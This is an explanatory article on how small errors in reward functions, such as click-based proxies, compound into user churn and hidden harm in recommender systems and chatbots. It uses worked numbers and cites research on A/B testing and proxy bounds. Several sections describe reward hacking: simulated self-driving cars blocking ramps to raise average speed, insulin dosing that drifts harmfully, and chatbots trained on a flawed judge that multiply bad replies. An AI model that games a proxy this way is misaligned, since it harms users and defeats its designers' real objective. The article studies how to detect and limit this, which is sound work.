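# How small errors in a reward function build up into lost users

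## Rewards, proxies and users who can leave

Search engines, social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots make long series of small decisions, such as which video to offer next or how to word a reply. Engineers steer them with a reward function, which scores each decision, and the system looks for decisions that make the total score large. Nobody can directly measure everything that a company and its users want. Engineers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks, in place of the true objective, which is what they would maximise if they could measure it. Any difference between the reward function in use and the true objective is a misspecification. A small misspecification may hardly matter in a single decision, but it can matter much more when each decision affects the next and dissatisfied users can leave.

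### One user, several visits

For example, a video feed might have a reward function that gives one point for each click and nothing for anything else. On Monday a woman opens it after work. The feed could offer her a cooking lesson with a plain title, or a video called "What everyone gets wrong about boiling eggs" that is mostly padding. People with her history click on the egg video slightly more often, so the feed offers that. She clicks and gives up after half a minute, but the feed still earns its point. On Tuesday her history includes that click, so similar titles fill more of her screen and she clicks more often than on Monday. Her clicks per visit peak by Thursday. She skips Friday, comes back once the following week, and then stops using the feed.

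Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) applies its standard terms to daily visits to Spotify. The state is everything the system has on record about the user at that moment: past recommendations, past listening, and context such as the device or the day of the week. The action is the set of items it recommends. The reward is the day's score, for which the paper gives two simple candidates: total listening time, or a single point if the user listened to anything at all, whether for five minutes or three hours. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

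Two more terms describe how far ahead the system counts. The horizon is the number of future decisions whose consequences enter the total. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the value of a policy is the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Maystre and colleagues interpret γ as the chance that a user is still active one period later, so a reward ten days away counts for less because the user may have left by then.

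To use invented numbers, suppose the woman with the egg video clicks 3 times a visit when titles are teasing and has a 90% chance of returning after each visit, while with plain titles she clicks 2.5 times and has a 95% chance of returning. Her expected lifetime total is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 30 clicks with teasing titles and 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 50 with plain ones. Teasing titles therefore get 20% more clicks per visit but 40% fewer overall. Plain titles have the higher expected total only if the system counts at least nine visits.

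In the egg example, the chance that a user returns depends on the titles, but in the Spotify model the chance of leaving is the same whatever the system recommends. Maystre and colleagues make this assumption to keep the modelled user journeys finite. As a result, a bored listener appears in the model as a run of silent days, never as a departure that the recommendations caused.

### Three different faults

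Critics tend to blame stories like this on "optimising for engagement". That phrase covers at least three faults, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The reward may measure the wrong thing. A click records how attractive a title looked, before the user could know whether the video was any good. Cunningham (2023), in a note on how social media platforms rank posts, compares this to selling apples by appearance alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. A longer horizon does not fix this. If the teasing titles instead brought the woman back 97% of the time, perhaps because there was always another small mystery to clear up, they would earn 100 clicks over her lifetime, twice as many as the plain titles. A system with unlimited foresight would then choose them however much she regretted the evenings. The remedy here is a better measure, which YouTube sought when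 it moved from clicks towards watch time in 2012.

The system may count too few future steps. With the original numbers, clicks worked well enough as a measure, favouring the better titles once the system counted at least nine visits. Maystre and colleagues found a similar problem in podcasts: the shows that people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they keep listening to. A system that ranks shows by the first listen will get this wrong even if listening time is the right thing to measure. Maystre and colleagues report that most of the industry trains on immediate responses, largely because long-term effects are hard to separate from noise. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes a system at Pinterest, makes the same complaint about click-through rates. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring the effect of one recommendation on months of listening to measuring the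 effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Even systems that plan ahead may not plan far. Maystre and colleagues cite earlier work on news and product recommendations that used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, with one recommendation per step. If the reward is constant, a factor of 0.4 gives the present and all future steps a combined weight of fewer than two recommendations, and a factor of 0.9 gives them a weight of ten.

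The data may also come only from users who stayed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a stylised example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the larger group have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves and is immediately replaced. The newcomer's group is drawn at random in proportion to the current membership, since new users tend to resemble existing ones. On average, the smaller group falls from just under half of the platform to about a quarter after ten rounds, and it keeps shrinking. Real users don't leave this quickly, but the example shows how a model that learns from whoever is present will have less and less evidence about the people it serves worst, even though the two groups were nearly equal at the start.

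### Measuring who comes back

Platforms distinguish engagement from retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines engagement as an action on an item, such as a click, a comment or time spent watching. Retention means that users keep coming back, and platforms usually track it by counting daily or monthly active users.

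Attrition, which the industry also calls churn, means that users leave for good. Few announce it, so researchers choose a cut-off. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a listener on a commercial music service as lost after 30 consecutive days without any interaction. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), an experiment on the job-matching site Wantedly Visit, counts people who were active before the test and never during it. Both rules will misclassify some users, such as a subscriber who returns after five weeks away. An advantage of the job-site rule is that its list of users predates the test, so those who leave remain in the data.

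Platforms measure these effects mainly with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts three days to three months. But the outcomes companies care about most take quarters or years to appear. Short tests can also bring back the problem of missing users, because they over-represent heavy users and leave out people who do not open the app during the test.

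A holdout addresses the time problem. The platform withholds one or more changes from a randomly chosen group of users for months or years and compares that group with everyone else. Holdouts are expensive to maintain and may deny some users a better product, so companies tend to reserve them for large changes.

### Four levels of objectives

The claim that a platform "maximises clicks" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company sets objectives:

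| Level | What it governs | Usual period | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goals | What a team or the whole company aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
| Holdout goals | Whether a team's work has paid off | 6 to 12 months | Difference from the holdout group in daily users, views, quality |
| Launch criteria | Whether a new feature goes live | 1 to 2 weeks | Difference between test groups in clicks, views, quality |
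| Ranking weights | Which item a user gets next | Each decision | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The ranking weights are the reward function in the narrowest sense. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the published code of the social network X predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, click on or linger over a post, or to block or report its author. The code then adds up these probabilities, with positive weights for the welcome responses and negative weights for the rest.

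Predicted engagement is a useful proxy for ranking posts but a less trustworthy one for deciding which changes to launch. Cunningham estimates that using it in ranking raises daily users by 1% to 9% in the long run, compared with feeds that show the newest posts first. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including the terms that pushed down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the group was more active by most measures after a month, with views up by about 0.4%, but less active after two years. A team judging the change by activity would probably have approved it after a two-week test and would have rejected it after two years. According to Cunningham, company leaders would generally give up substantial engagement for retention, and teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because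 engagement is easier to measure.

Company goals can rest on proxies too, and it is not always clear whether a number is a goal or a proxy. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a deposition that time spent had been one of the company's major engagement goals, but that the company had focused on other measures for most of the past ten years, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a separate trial in Los Angeles, a lawyer showed jurors a 2022 document that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg answered that such milestones were expectations, not goals. According to the Daily Journal, he also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. If teams work towards a milestone, it may make little practical difference whether it is an expectation or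 a goal.

### Lost users and harmed users

A bad proxy can drive people away and can harm people who stay, but either can happen without the other. Someone who finds a feed dull and deletes it has lost very little, and a person who leaves a job site may have found a job. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial alleges that Instagram and YouTube hooked her in childhood and caused anxiety and depression while she kept using them. Meta denies the accusations.

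According to Cunningham, low-quality social media content such as clickbait and scams draws engagement but tends to reduce retention, so a platform that rewarded retention would have a commercial reason to remove it. Abuse, hate speech and other material that he calls sensitive often increases both engagement and retention, and reducing it often shrinks the platform's audience. Even a reward function that tracked retention perfectly might well favor keeping this material.

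Detecting harm among users who stay requires a measure other than their behaviour, and the most obvious option is to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking by what users say they want gave less prominence to emotionally charged, divisive posts than ranking by engagement did, though it might also reinforce bias towards users' own groups. Surveys can miss harm too, because people often rate misinformation as informative, as Cunningham notes. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broader measures, such as well-being or political polarisation, by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation over one to six months. They caution that this does not prove ranking has no effect, because experiments on individual users don't capture its effects on publishers and society.

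### What "compounding" can mean

People who say that small errors compound may have any of three things in mind.

In the simplest case, the errors add up. If each misleading title wastes half a minute of the woman's time, ten waste five minutes and a thousand waste over eight hours. The total grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and no decision makes the next one worse.

Loss can also grow faster than the number of decisions, because an early error changes the situation in which the system makes later ones. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) describes a platform that misjudges the tastes of younger users. Those users spend more time on a rival, so the platform collects less data about them, its predictions for them get worse, and more of them leave. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the users or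 data from which it later learns. The music logs that Shashidhar and colleagues studied are consistent with such a loop, since close to half of the listeners with niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with popular tastes. The gap does not prove the loop by itself, because niche listeners might leave more readily for other reasons. Such a loop also does not have to keep escalating. In the model that Shashidhar and colleagues built, both groups can stay if the majority is not too dominant or if their tastes are distinct enough for the system to tell them apart. Attrition also limits the damage, because a user can leave only once. In the egg example, the feed's expected shortfall levels off at 20 clicks. Mathematical bounds on this kind of growth depend heavily on how an early mistake affects later decisions.

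Finally, errors can build up through a company's launch decisions. A platform that launches hundreds of changes a year may accept many losses too small for any single test to detect. If each of fifty launches cut the number of returning users by 0.1%, the platform would end up with nearly 5% fewer. Losses add up like this only if the errors are in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel, but a launch criterion that consistently undervalues quality would let the same kind of loss through every time. A company can measure the combined effect by withholding all the changes from one group of users for months, although the comparison won't by itself show which launches did the damage.

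## How a small reward error grows with the number of decisions

How fast the loss grows depends mainly on what the system gets wrong. A small error in the value the reward function assigns to a visit causes a loss that grows in proportion to the number of visits. If the error is in the estimated chance that the user will come back, the loss can grow much faster, because every later visit depends on that chance. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, but the theorems that generalise it rely on assumptions that often don't hold for live products.

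### A reward that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε, whatever the state and whatever the action. The present decision then adds an error of at most ε to a policy's total, the next one adds at most γε, the one after that at most γ²ε, and so on. Altogether, the system misjudges the value of the policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

When the system chooses between policies, the loss can be twice the largest error in valuing a single policy. The system may underrate the best policy by ε/(1 − γ) and overrate a worse one by the same amount, so the policy that is best for the wrong reward can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same doubling argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for systems that also mispredict what happens next.

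With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward error of at most ε = 0.01 per step, the limit on the total loss is 2. Suppose one option has a true reward of 0.50 per step but scores 0.49, while another has a true reward of 0.481 but scores 0.491. The system picks the second option because it scores 0.001 higher, and loses 0.019 of true reward at every step. The discount weights add up to 100, so the total loss is 1.9, close to the limit.

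The loss of 1.9 is much larger than the error of 0.01, but it is only 3.8% of the 50 that the better option would have given. Over ten undiscounted steps, the system loses 0.19 out of 5, which is also 3.8%. This share is the same at any horizon, so the loss from a uniform error grows only in proportion to the attainable reward. The share does depend on how much reward is available at each step. If the better option gave only 0.02 per step, the same error of 0.01 could lead the system to choose an option that gives 0.001, losing 95% of the attainable total.

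The bound holds even when recommendations change the user, because ε covers every state the user might end up in. This also makes it hard to apply to a live product, since the score would have to be within ε of the true reward for bored users, for users about to leave, and for kinds of video that nobody has uploaded yet. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) do not assume a uniform limit in *Correlated Proxies*, because they found that in many realistic cases a proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The bound also assumes that the system plans over the whole horizon and correctly predicts how users will react.

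### An error in the chance of leaving

If a user leaves with probability 1% after each visit, the expected lifetime is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 visits. At 1.1%, it is 90.9 visits, so an error that raises the probability of leaving by 0.001 shortens the expected lifetime by 9.1 visits. If each visit is worth one point, that is a loss of 9.1 points, whereas an error of 0.001 in each visit's score lowers the total over 100 visits by only 0.1 points.

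Write q for the old probability of leaving and q′ for the new one. The number of visits lost is

1/q − 1/q′ = (q′ − q) × (1/q) × (1/q′),

or the error times the old lifetime times the new lifetime. On each visit, the platform runs an extra 0.001 risk of losing a user who would otherwise have had 100 more visits ahead, which costs 0.1 visits on average. It runs that risk 90.9 times, and 0.1 × 90.9 is 9.1.

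The difference takes time to appear. This table counts the expected loss over the first 10, 100 and 1,000 possible visits:

| Possible visits counted | Loss if each visit's score is wrong by 0.001 | Loss if the chance of leaving is 0.001 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.1 |

Between 10 and 100 visits, the loss from the wrong score grows about sevenfold, while the loss from extra departures grows about sixtyfold. The loss from departures grows roughly with the square of the number of visits at first, then levels off once most users would have left anyway.

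The same increase in the chance of leaving loses more visits from loyal users. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each visit, adding 0.1 percentage points shortens their expected lifetime by about a tenth of a visit. If the chance is 0.1%, the same increase halves the expected lifetime from 1,000 visits to 500. All these figures assume that a user's chance of leaving stays the same from visit to visit. In a real group, the chance varies between people, so the average changes as less loyal users leave.

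As with the egg video, a system that counts clicks can make this kind of error even if it predicts every click correctly. If teasing titles raised the chance of leaving from 1% to only 1.1%, they would need 10% more clicks per visit to break even. If plain titles get 1 click per visit, the score leaves out a loss of 0.1 clicks per visit, a hundred times the 0.001 change in probability. The uniform bound still holds, but ε is much larger than that change.

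### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a standard bound that covers both kinds of error, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the score is wrong by at most ε_R, and that the predicted probabilities of the next state are wrong by at most ε_T when all the differences are added up. The system then misjudges any policy by at most

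ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The horizon, or number of decisions, multiplies the reward error once and the prediction error twice. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the prediction-error term using the largest possible total reward, which helps show why. A prediction can go wrong at any of many steps, and each mistake can affect all the remaining reward.

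Adding 0.001 to the chance of leaving also takes 0.001 off the chance of staying, so ε_T is 0.002. If γ = 0.99 represents the original 1% chance of leaving, the lemma limits the loss to 9.9 visits. That is close to the true figure, but the lemma becomes useless for larger errors. With an extra 5% chance of leaving, its limit is 495 visits, even though the user was expected to make only 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which in effect counts the same misplaced probability again at every step. Their tighter bound limits the loss to 83 visits.

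To prove that no smaller bound is possible, Lobel and Parr construct a world with two states. The first gives a reward of 1 point per step forever. In the mistaken version of that world, each step carries a small chance of moving to the second state, which gives no reward and has no way out. The same arithmetic applies when a user leaves for good, so permanent departure is as damaging as any error of that size can be.

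The lemma assumes that both limits hold in every state and that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A platform can check its average predictions against its logs, but not its predictions for states missing from the logs. The logs also contain little information about why someone has lost interest.

A system can also miss this kind of damage when it compares its choices carefully. Regret is the reward that a system missed by not following a better rule. The usual measure, external regret, ignores the effect of earlier choices on the rewards now available. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (Lindner, Heidari and Krause, 2021) studies repeated choices in which an option's reward changes each time the system picks it. In one example, an option gives a smaller reward than the alternative at first but eventually gives a larger one. Standard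 algorithms kept choosing the alternative. Similarly, a feed that shows teasing titles could do well by external regret if earlier titles have trained the user to expect them, so that they really are the best choice each day.

Policy regret is the gap between the reward the system earned and the reward it would have earned if it had followed a different policy from the start. Lindner and colleagues prove that their algorithm brings the average policy regret per decision towards zero. The proof requires an option's reward to depend only on how often the system has chosen it, to rise by smaller and smaller amounts before any decline, and to be observable without noise. But user behaviour is noisy, and a user's interest in cooking videos also depends on what else the feed has shown. Lindner and colleagues offer a method for noisy rewards, but they don't prove the same result for it.

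### Accurate on past data

Engineers rarely know the largest error in a reward function. They usually measure its average error on past data, which gives no comparable guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the problem for chatbots whose reward function comes from people's choices between replies. Training moves the chatbot towards replies that score well, including replies that were rare or absent in the data. If the reward function overrates some of them, training will tend to make the chatbot produce those replies more often.

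Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case. For example, a chatbot might give a bad reply once in 1,000 times. People value good replies at 0 and bad ones at −1, but an automated judge gives the bad ones +0.5. The judge's average error is only 0.0015. Training then raises the judge's score while penalising the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. Bad replies rise from 0.1% to 13% with a moderate penalty, and to 96% with half that penalty.

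The paper's theorem shows that the loss is at most the product of three things: the strength of the training, the remaining error on the replies that experts have labelled, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor measures how much more often a trained chatbot would give some reply than that reply appears in the labelled sample. In the example, training makes the bad replies over 900 times as common, so a tiny average error can cause a large loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, this amplification is unavoidable in the worst case.

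More data of the same kind may not help much. Suppose there are 1,000 bad replies, all equally rare, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the reply it covers. By the paper's formula, even 1.9 million labels on the chatbot's ordinary replies would very probably leave enough errors for strong training to exploit. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the experts labelled a sample weighted towards unlikely replies from a chatbot already trained on the judge. When Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this approach on drafting clinical notes, it reduced the problem, while labelling ordinary outputs did not.

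Their method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's, which they admit is usually impossible to verify. The theorem also treats each output separately, so it does not cover a user who comes back the next day in a different mood. The warning about coverage still applies to feeds, because once a feed starts to reward a certain style of title, publishers may produce far more of it than the old data contained.

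A learned reward function can also mistakenly reward something that people value only because it usually leads to what they want. For example, viewers may like opening a video only because a good video tends to follow, but the learned function may reward the opening itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a slight error of this kind produces a policy that performs very badly on the true reward, though a single constructed example can't show how common the problem is.

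### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

Most proxies start out reasonable, since clicks and satisfaction tend to go together. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by requiring a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured over the states and actions that an existing policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy but getting less true reward than the existing policy achieved.

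One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars in a stream of human traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because the two go together in ordinary driving. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto the highway, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Ordinary drivers almost never block ramps like this, so the problem didn't show up in the correlation.

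Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With both gains in standard deviations under the existing policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the old one, giving heavy weight to increases in rare cases. For example, suppose r = 0.8 and a feed raises the share of a common type of title from a half to three quarters. Then χ² is 0.25, and if the proxy rises by half a standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. If the feed instead raises a style's share from one recommendation in 1,000 to one in two, χ² is about 249, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 9.5 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

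The researchers then used χ² as a training penalty, either on changes in the action chosen in each state or on changes in the whole mix of states and actions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Units differ between tasks, and higher (less negative) values are better.

| Simulated task | Existing policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on states and actions | True reward |
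|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The proxy alone did far worse than the existing policy in all three tasks. In the insulin task, a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of the drug led to slightly smaller doses, which together took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of a broad class of penalties on actions alone can guarantee that such drift won't happen. A feed that limits how much each day's recommendations may change has the same weakness, because many small changes can still change a user greatly. The problem disappears when decisions don't affect later ones, as in chatbot training that scores single replies, but it returns in longer conversations.

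The theorem requires a known, positive correlation and a new policy that never reaches situations the old one never reached. A live product rarely meets either condition. Its operators cannot measure the correlation because they cannot observe the true objective, and new formats and content create situations the old policy never reached. The tabulated results also use the penalty strength that worked best, which a company could not identify without knowing the true reward. Even when a better policy exists, the formula may be unable to certify that it is better.

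Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address the uncertainty by training against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The method still relies on an assumed correlation, which doesn't limit how low the true reward could be in cases the old policy never reached.

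### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy may measure part of the objective perfectly and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommendation system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

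Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, so it starts at 2. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, all four reach 5, which raises the proxy to 10 and the total to 20. A company that judged the system at this point would be right to call it a success. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each, and the proxy rises to 14.1 while the total falls to 14.1.

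Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions every incomplete proxy eventually does harm, however the system optimises it. The proof requires that more of each quantity is always better and that a shared limit forces trade-offs between them. It also requires that moving far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each quantity has diminishing returns. If at least one omitted quantity can also fall far enough, the true objective eventually falls below any given level. In the numerical example nothing could fall below zero, so the damage was limited.

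Some of these conditions are plausible for a feed, since attention is limited and most good things have diminishing returns. But if the feed is not already using attention well, better ranking can improve both engagement and quality. Users can also leave, which limits how much a platform can lose. The least realistic assumption is that the company never changes the proxy while the system optimizes it to the limit. A company also cannot use the theorem to predict whether the decline will begin next month or in ten years.

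Changing the proxy can prevent the decline. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement quality are scarce, and raising them uses little of the shared limit, so they are the right things to reward. Once all four quantities reach 5, rewarding only those two no longer helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps improve the true objective if the designers always reward whatever is currently most valuable at the margin and revise the proxy before the system has moved too far. The proof also requires that the system reduce the omitted quantities only where this serves the proxy. Without that condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The designers also have to know when well-being has become the scarce quantity, but they left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

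### When a proxy is safe

Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, give conditions under which a recommender can rely on a proxy that does not equal long-run value. For any two items that the system could offer the same user at the same moment, the difference in the proxy, multiplied by a fixed scale, must be within δ of the difference in long-run value. The long-run value of the item that the proxy ranks highest is then at most δ below that of the best item.

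For a proxy that predicts an immediate response, such as a click, δ has two parts. The first is twice the largest error in the predicted response. The second is the largest difference between items in their effect on the user's future value. If every item leaves the user equally likely to return and equally valuable afterwards, the second part is zero and accurate click predictions are enough. If one item raises the chance of leaving from 1% to 1.1%, the second part is about 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 per visit, as in the lifetime calculation, and better click predictions don't reduce it.

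A company could look for such differences with A/B tests. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes around 160,000 users in each group. A large platform can run a test that size to compare two versions of its feed, but not to compare every pair of videos.

The choice of reward also determines what the guarantee covers. Si and Wei note that a limit on lost clicks or likes implies a limit on how much shorter sessions become only if something links those responses to the decision to leave. Their own simulator includes such a link. In one setting, a user's patience falls by 1 after a set of recommendations that gets a positive response and by 2 after one that gets none, and the session ends when patience runs out. Their method kept session length competitive with other systems, but a click in this simulator always helps to keep the user, so the simulator cannot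 represent a title that gets the click but loses the user's trust.

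## How rising averages can hide departing users

During an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ads were now more relevant compared with the ordinary results.

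Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a team working towards them could have treated the bug as a success. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to that of a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, but gradually loses customers to competitors. They don't say how many people the poor results drove away, but in one test where a bug gave people a very bad experience, the affected groups were still less active than before three months later.

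### Users, sessions and queries

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by writing the number of distinct queries in a month as a product:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have five sessions of two queries, for a total of 10,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 11,000. If 100 users then leave, the total falls to 9,900, even though each remaining user makes 10% more queries than before.

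An A/B test can't show that last step, because its design fixes the number of users in each group. When a platform splits its users evenly, both groups contain about the same number of people, and someone who searches on the first day and then switches to a competitor still counts as one user. A large difference between the two counts usually means the test has a bug.

Queries per session is hard to interpret, since a fall may mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged tests, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This measure also picks up some departures. The person who switched on the first day contributes one session, while someone who stayed may contribute ten, so each early departure lowers the average. *Introduction and Motivation*, a later chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes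 how Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, so that a team can't succeed by covering the site with advertisements.

Sessions per user is difficult to measure precisely. A longer test is normally more precise because more people take part. But when Kohavi and colleagues followed this measure for a month, the precision hardly improved, because the spread between users grew faster than the average. Bing therefore needed more users in each test rather than longer tests. Using this measure also assumes that a better experience will eventually bring in more users each month, an assumption no single test can check.

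### A gain that turns into a loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change to a feed raises daily visits per remaining user by 5%, from 1 to 1.05, and raises each user's daily chance of leaving from 1% to 1.1%. Two groups of 10,000 users start on the same day, one with each version, and nobody joins later.

| Day | Users left, old version | Users left, new version | Visits that day, new against old | Total visits so far, new against old |
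|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | +5.0% | +500 |
| 14 | 8,687 | 8,565 | +3.5% | +6,000 |
| 49 | 6,111 | 5,816 | −0.1% | +10,500 |
| 124 | 2,876 | 2,537 | −7.4% | about 0 |
| All lifetimes | 0 | 0 | | −45,500 |

Visits per remaining user are 5% higher every day, so a chart of that average would never reveal the problem. A two-week test would also show more visits in total. The new version's daily total falls below the old version's around day 49, and by around day 124 the shortfall has cancelled the earlier gains. Over the users' whole lifetimes, the new version gets 4.5% fewer visits. As with the teasing titles, a gain in activity of more than 10% would have outweighed the extra departures.

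*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon et al., 2026) models a similar case, in which a streaming service adds an advertisement between streams. At first people notice the advertisements and click on them, but later they learn to ignore them, and some get annoyed and leave. The researchers simulated this using two weeks of clicks from 41,768 users. Clicks rose in the first week, and the long-run effect on clicks per active user was close to zero, so a company that looked only at those two results might well have kept the advertisements. When the researchers also counted departures, the total value of users' future clicks was lower than without the change. They built the extra departures into the simulation, so the result does not show how often real advertisements drive people away.

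### When the least active users leave

In the feed example, the people who stayed became more active, but an average can also rise when nobody becomes more active. Suppose that 50 people visit a site ten times a month and another 50 visit twice, making 600 visits and an average of 6. If 25 of the light users leave, the remaining 75 people make 550 visits, an average of 7.3. The average rises by 22% while total visits fall by 8%. If everyone who stayed then cut their visits by 18%, the average would return to 6, but total visits would be a quarter lower than at the start.

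If 25 heavy users left instead, the average would fall to 4.7, and the company might wrongly conclude that the remaining users had lost interest.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes similar distortions in tests at Microsoft. One test made links on the MSN home page open in a new browser tab. The home page's average loading time rose by more than 8%, which puzzled the team because the change was a single line of code. In the old version, people often returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. With the new tabs, the home page stayed open, so these quick reloads dropped out of the average.

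In a Bing test, sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among people who didn't, but not among all users combined. The new version showed the links to fewer people. Those who stopped seeing them were less active than the average in the group they left and more active than the average in the group they joined, so both averages rose. Bing had chosen sessions per user because of its association with satisfaction, but even this measure can mislead when a change affects who belongs to a group. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend checking whether the change has altered the size of each group and reporting both counts used to calculate any ratio.

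### New users in place of old ones

A company's count of active users includes new users, who can make up for those who have left. Suppose the feed has 10,000 users and gains 100 a day, just enough to replace the 1% who leave. After the change, the user base shrinks towards 9,091, a 9.1% drop. But after two weeks it is only 1.3% smaller, and the newcomers keep total visits above the old level until around day 68, nearly three weeks longer than in the fixed group.

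If an advertising campaign raises arrivals to 110 a day at the same time, the user base stays at 10,000, and both visits per user and total visits are 5% higher. None of these figures would give the company reason to worry, even though the average newcomer will now make about 95 visits instead of 100 and the company has to recruit 10% more people to keep the same number of users.

The number of users can even grow before it shrinks. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform with steady arrivals and a new algorithm that serves one group much better and another slightly worse. The user base grows for two periods and stays above its starting level until the seventh. It eventually settles about 3.5% below that level, because the second group is larger and its losses take longer to build up.

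Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, tracks arrivals and departures separately. Each day it sorts everyone who has ever used the app into seven groups:

- Four groups are active that day: new users, "current" users who were also active in the past week, people returning after more than a week, and people returning after more than 30 days.
- Three groups are absent: people who were active within the past week, people who were last active within the past month, and "dormant" users who have been away for at least 30 days.

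The company developed this system after growth in daily users stalled in 2018. Its simulations suggested that the best way to restart growth was to raise the share of current users who came back the next day. According to Customer Experience Dive (2026), that share rose by about a percentage point over the year to mid-2026, while daily active users grew by 23% to 58.7 million. Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, said tiny changes in the daily return rate compound into large changes in daily users. For example, if a rate rises from 95% to 96%, the average unbroken run of daily use grows from 20 days to 25.

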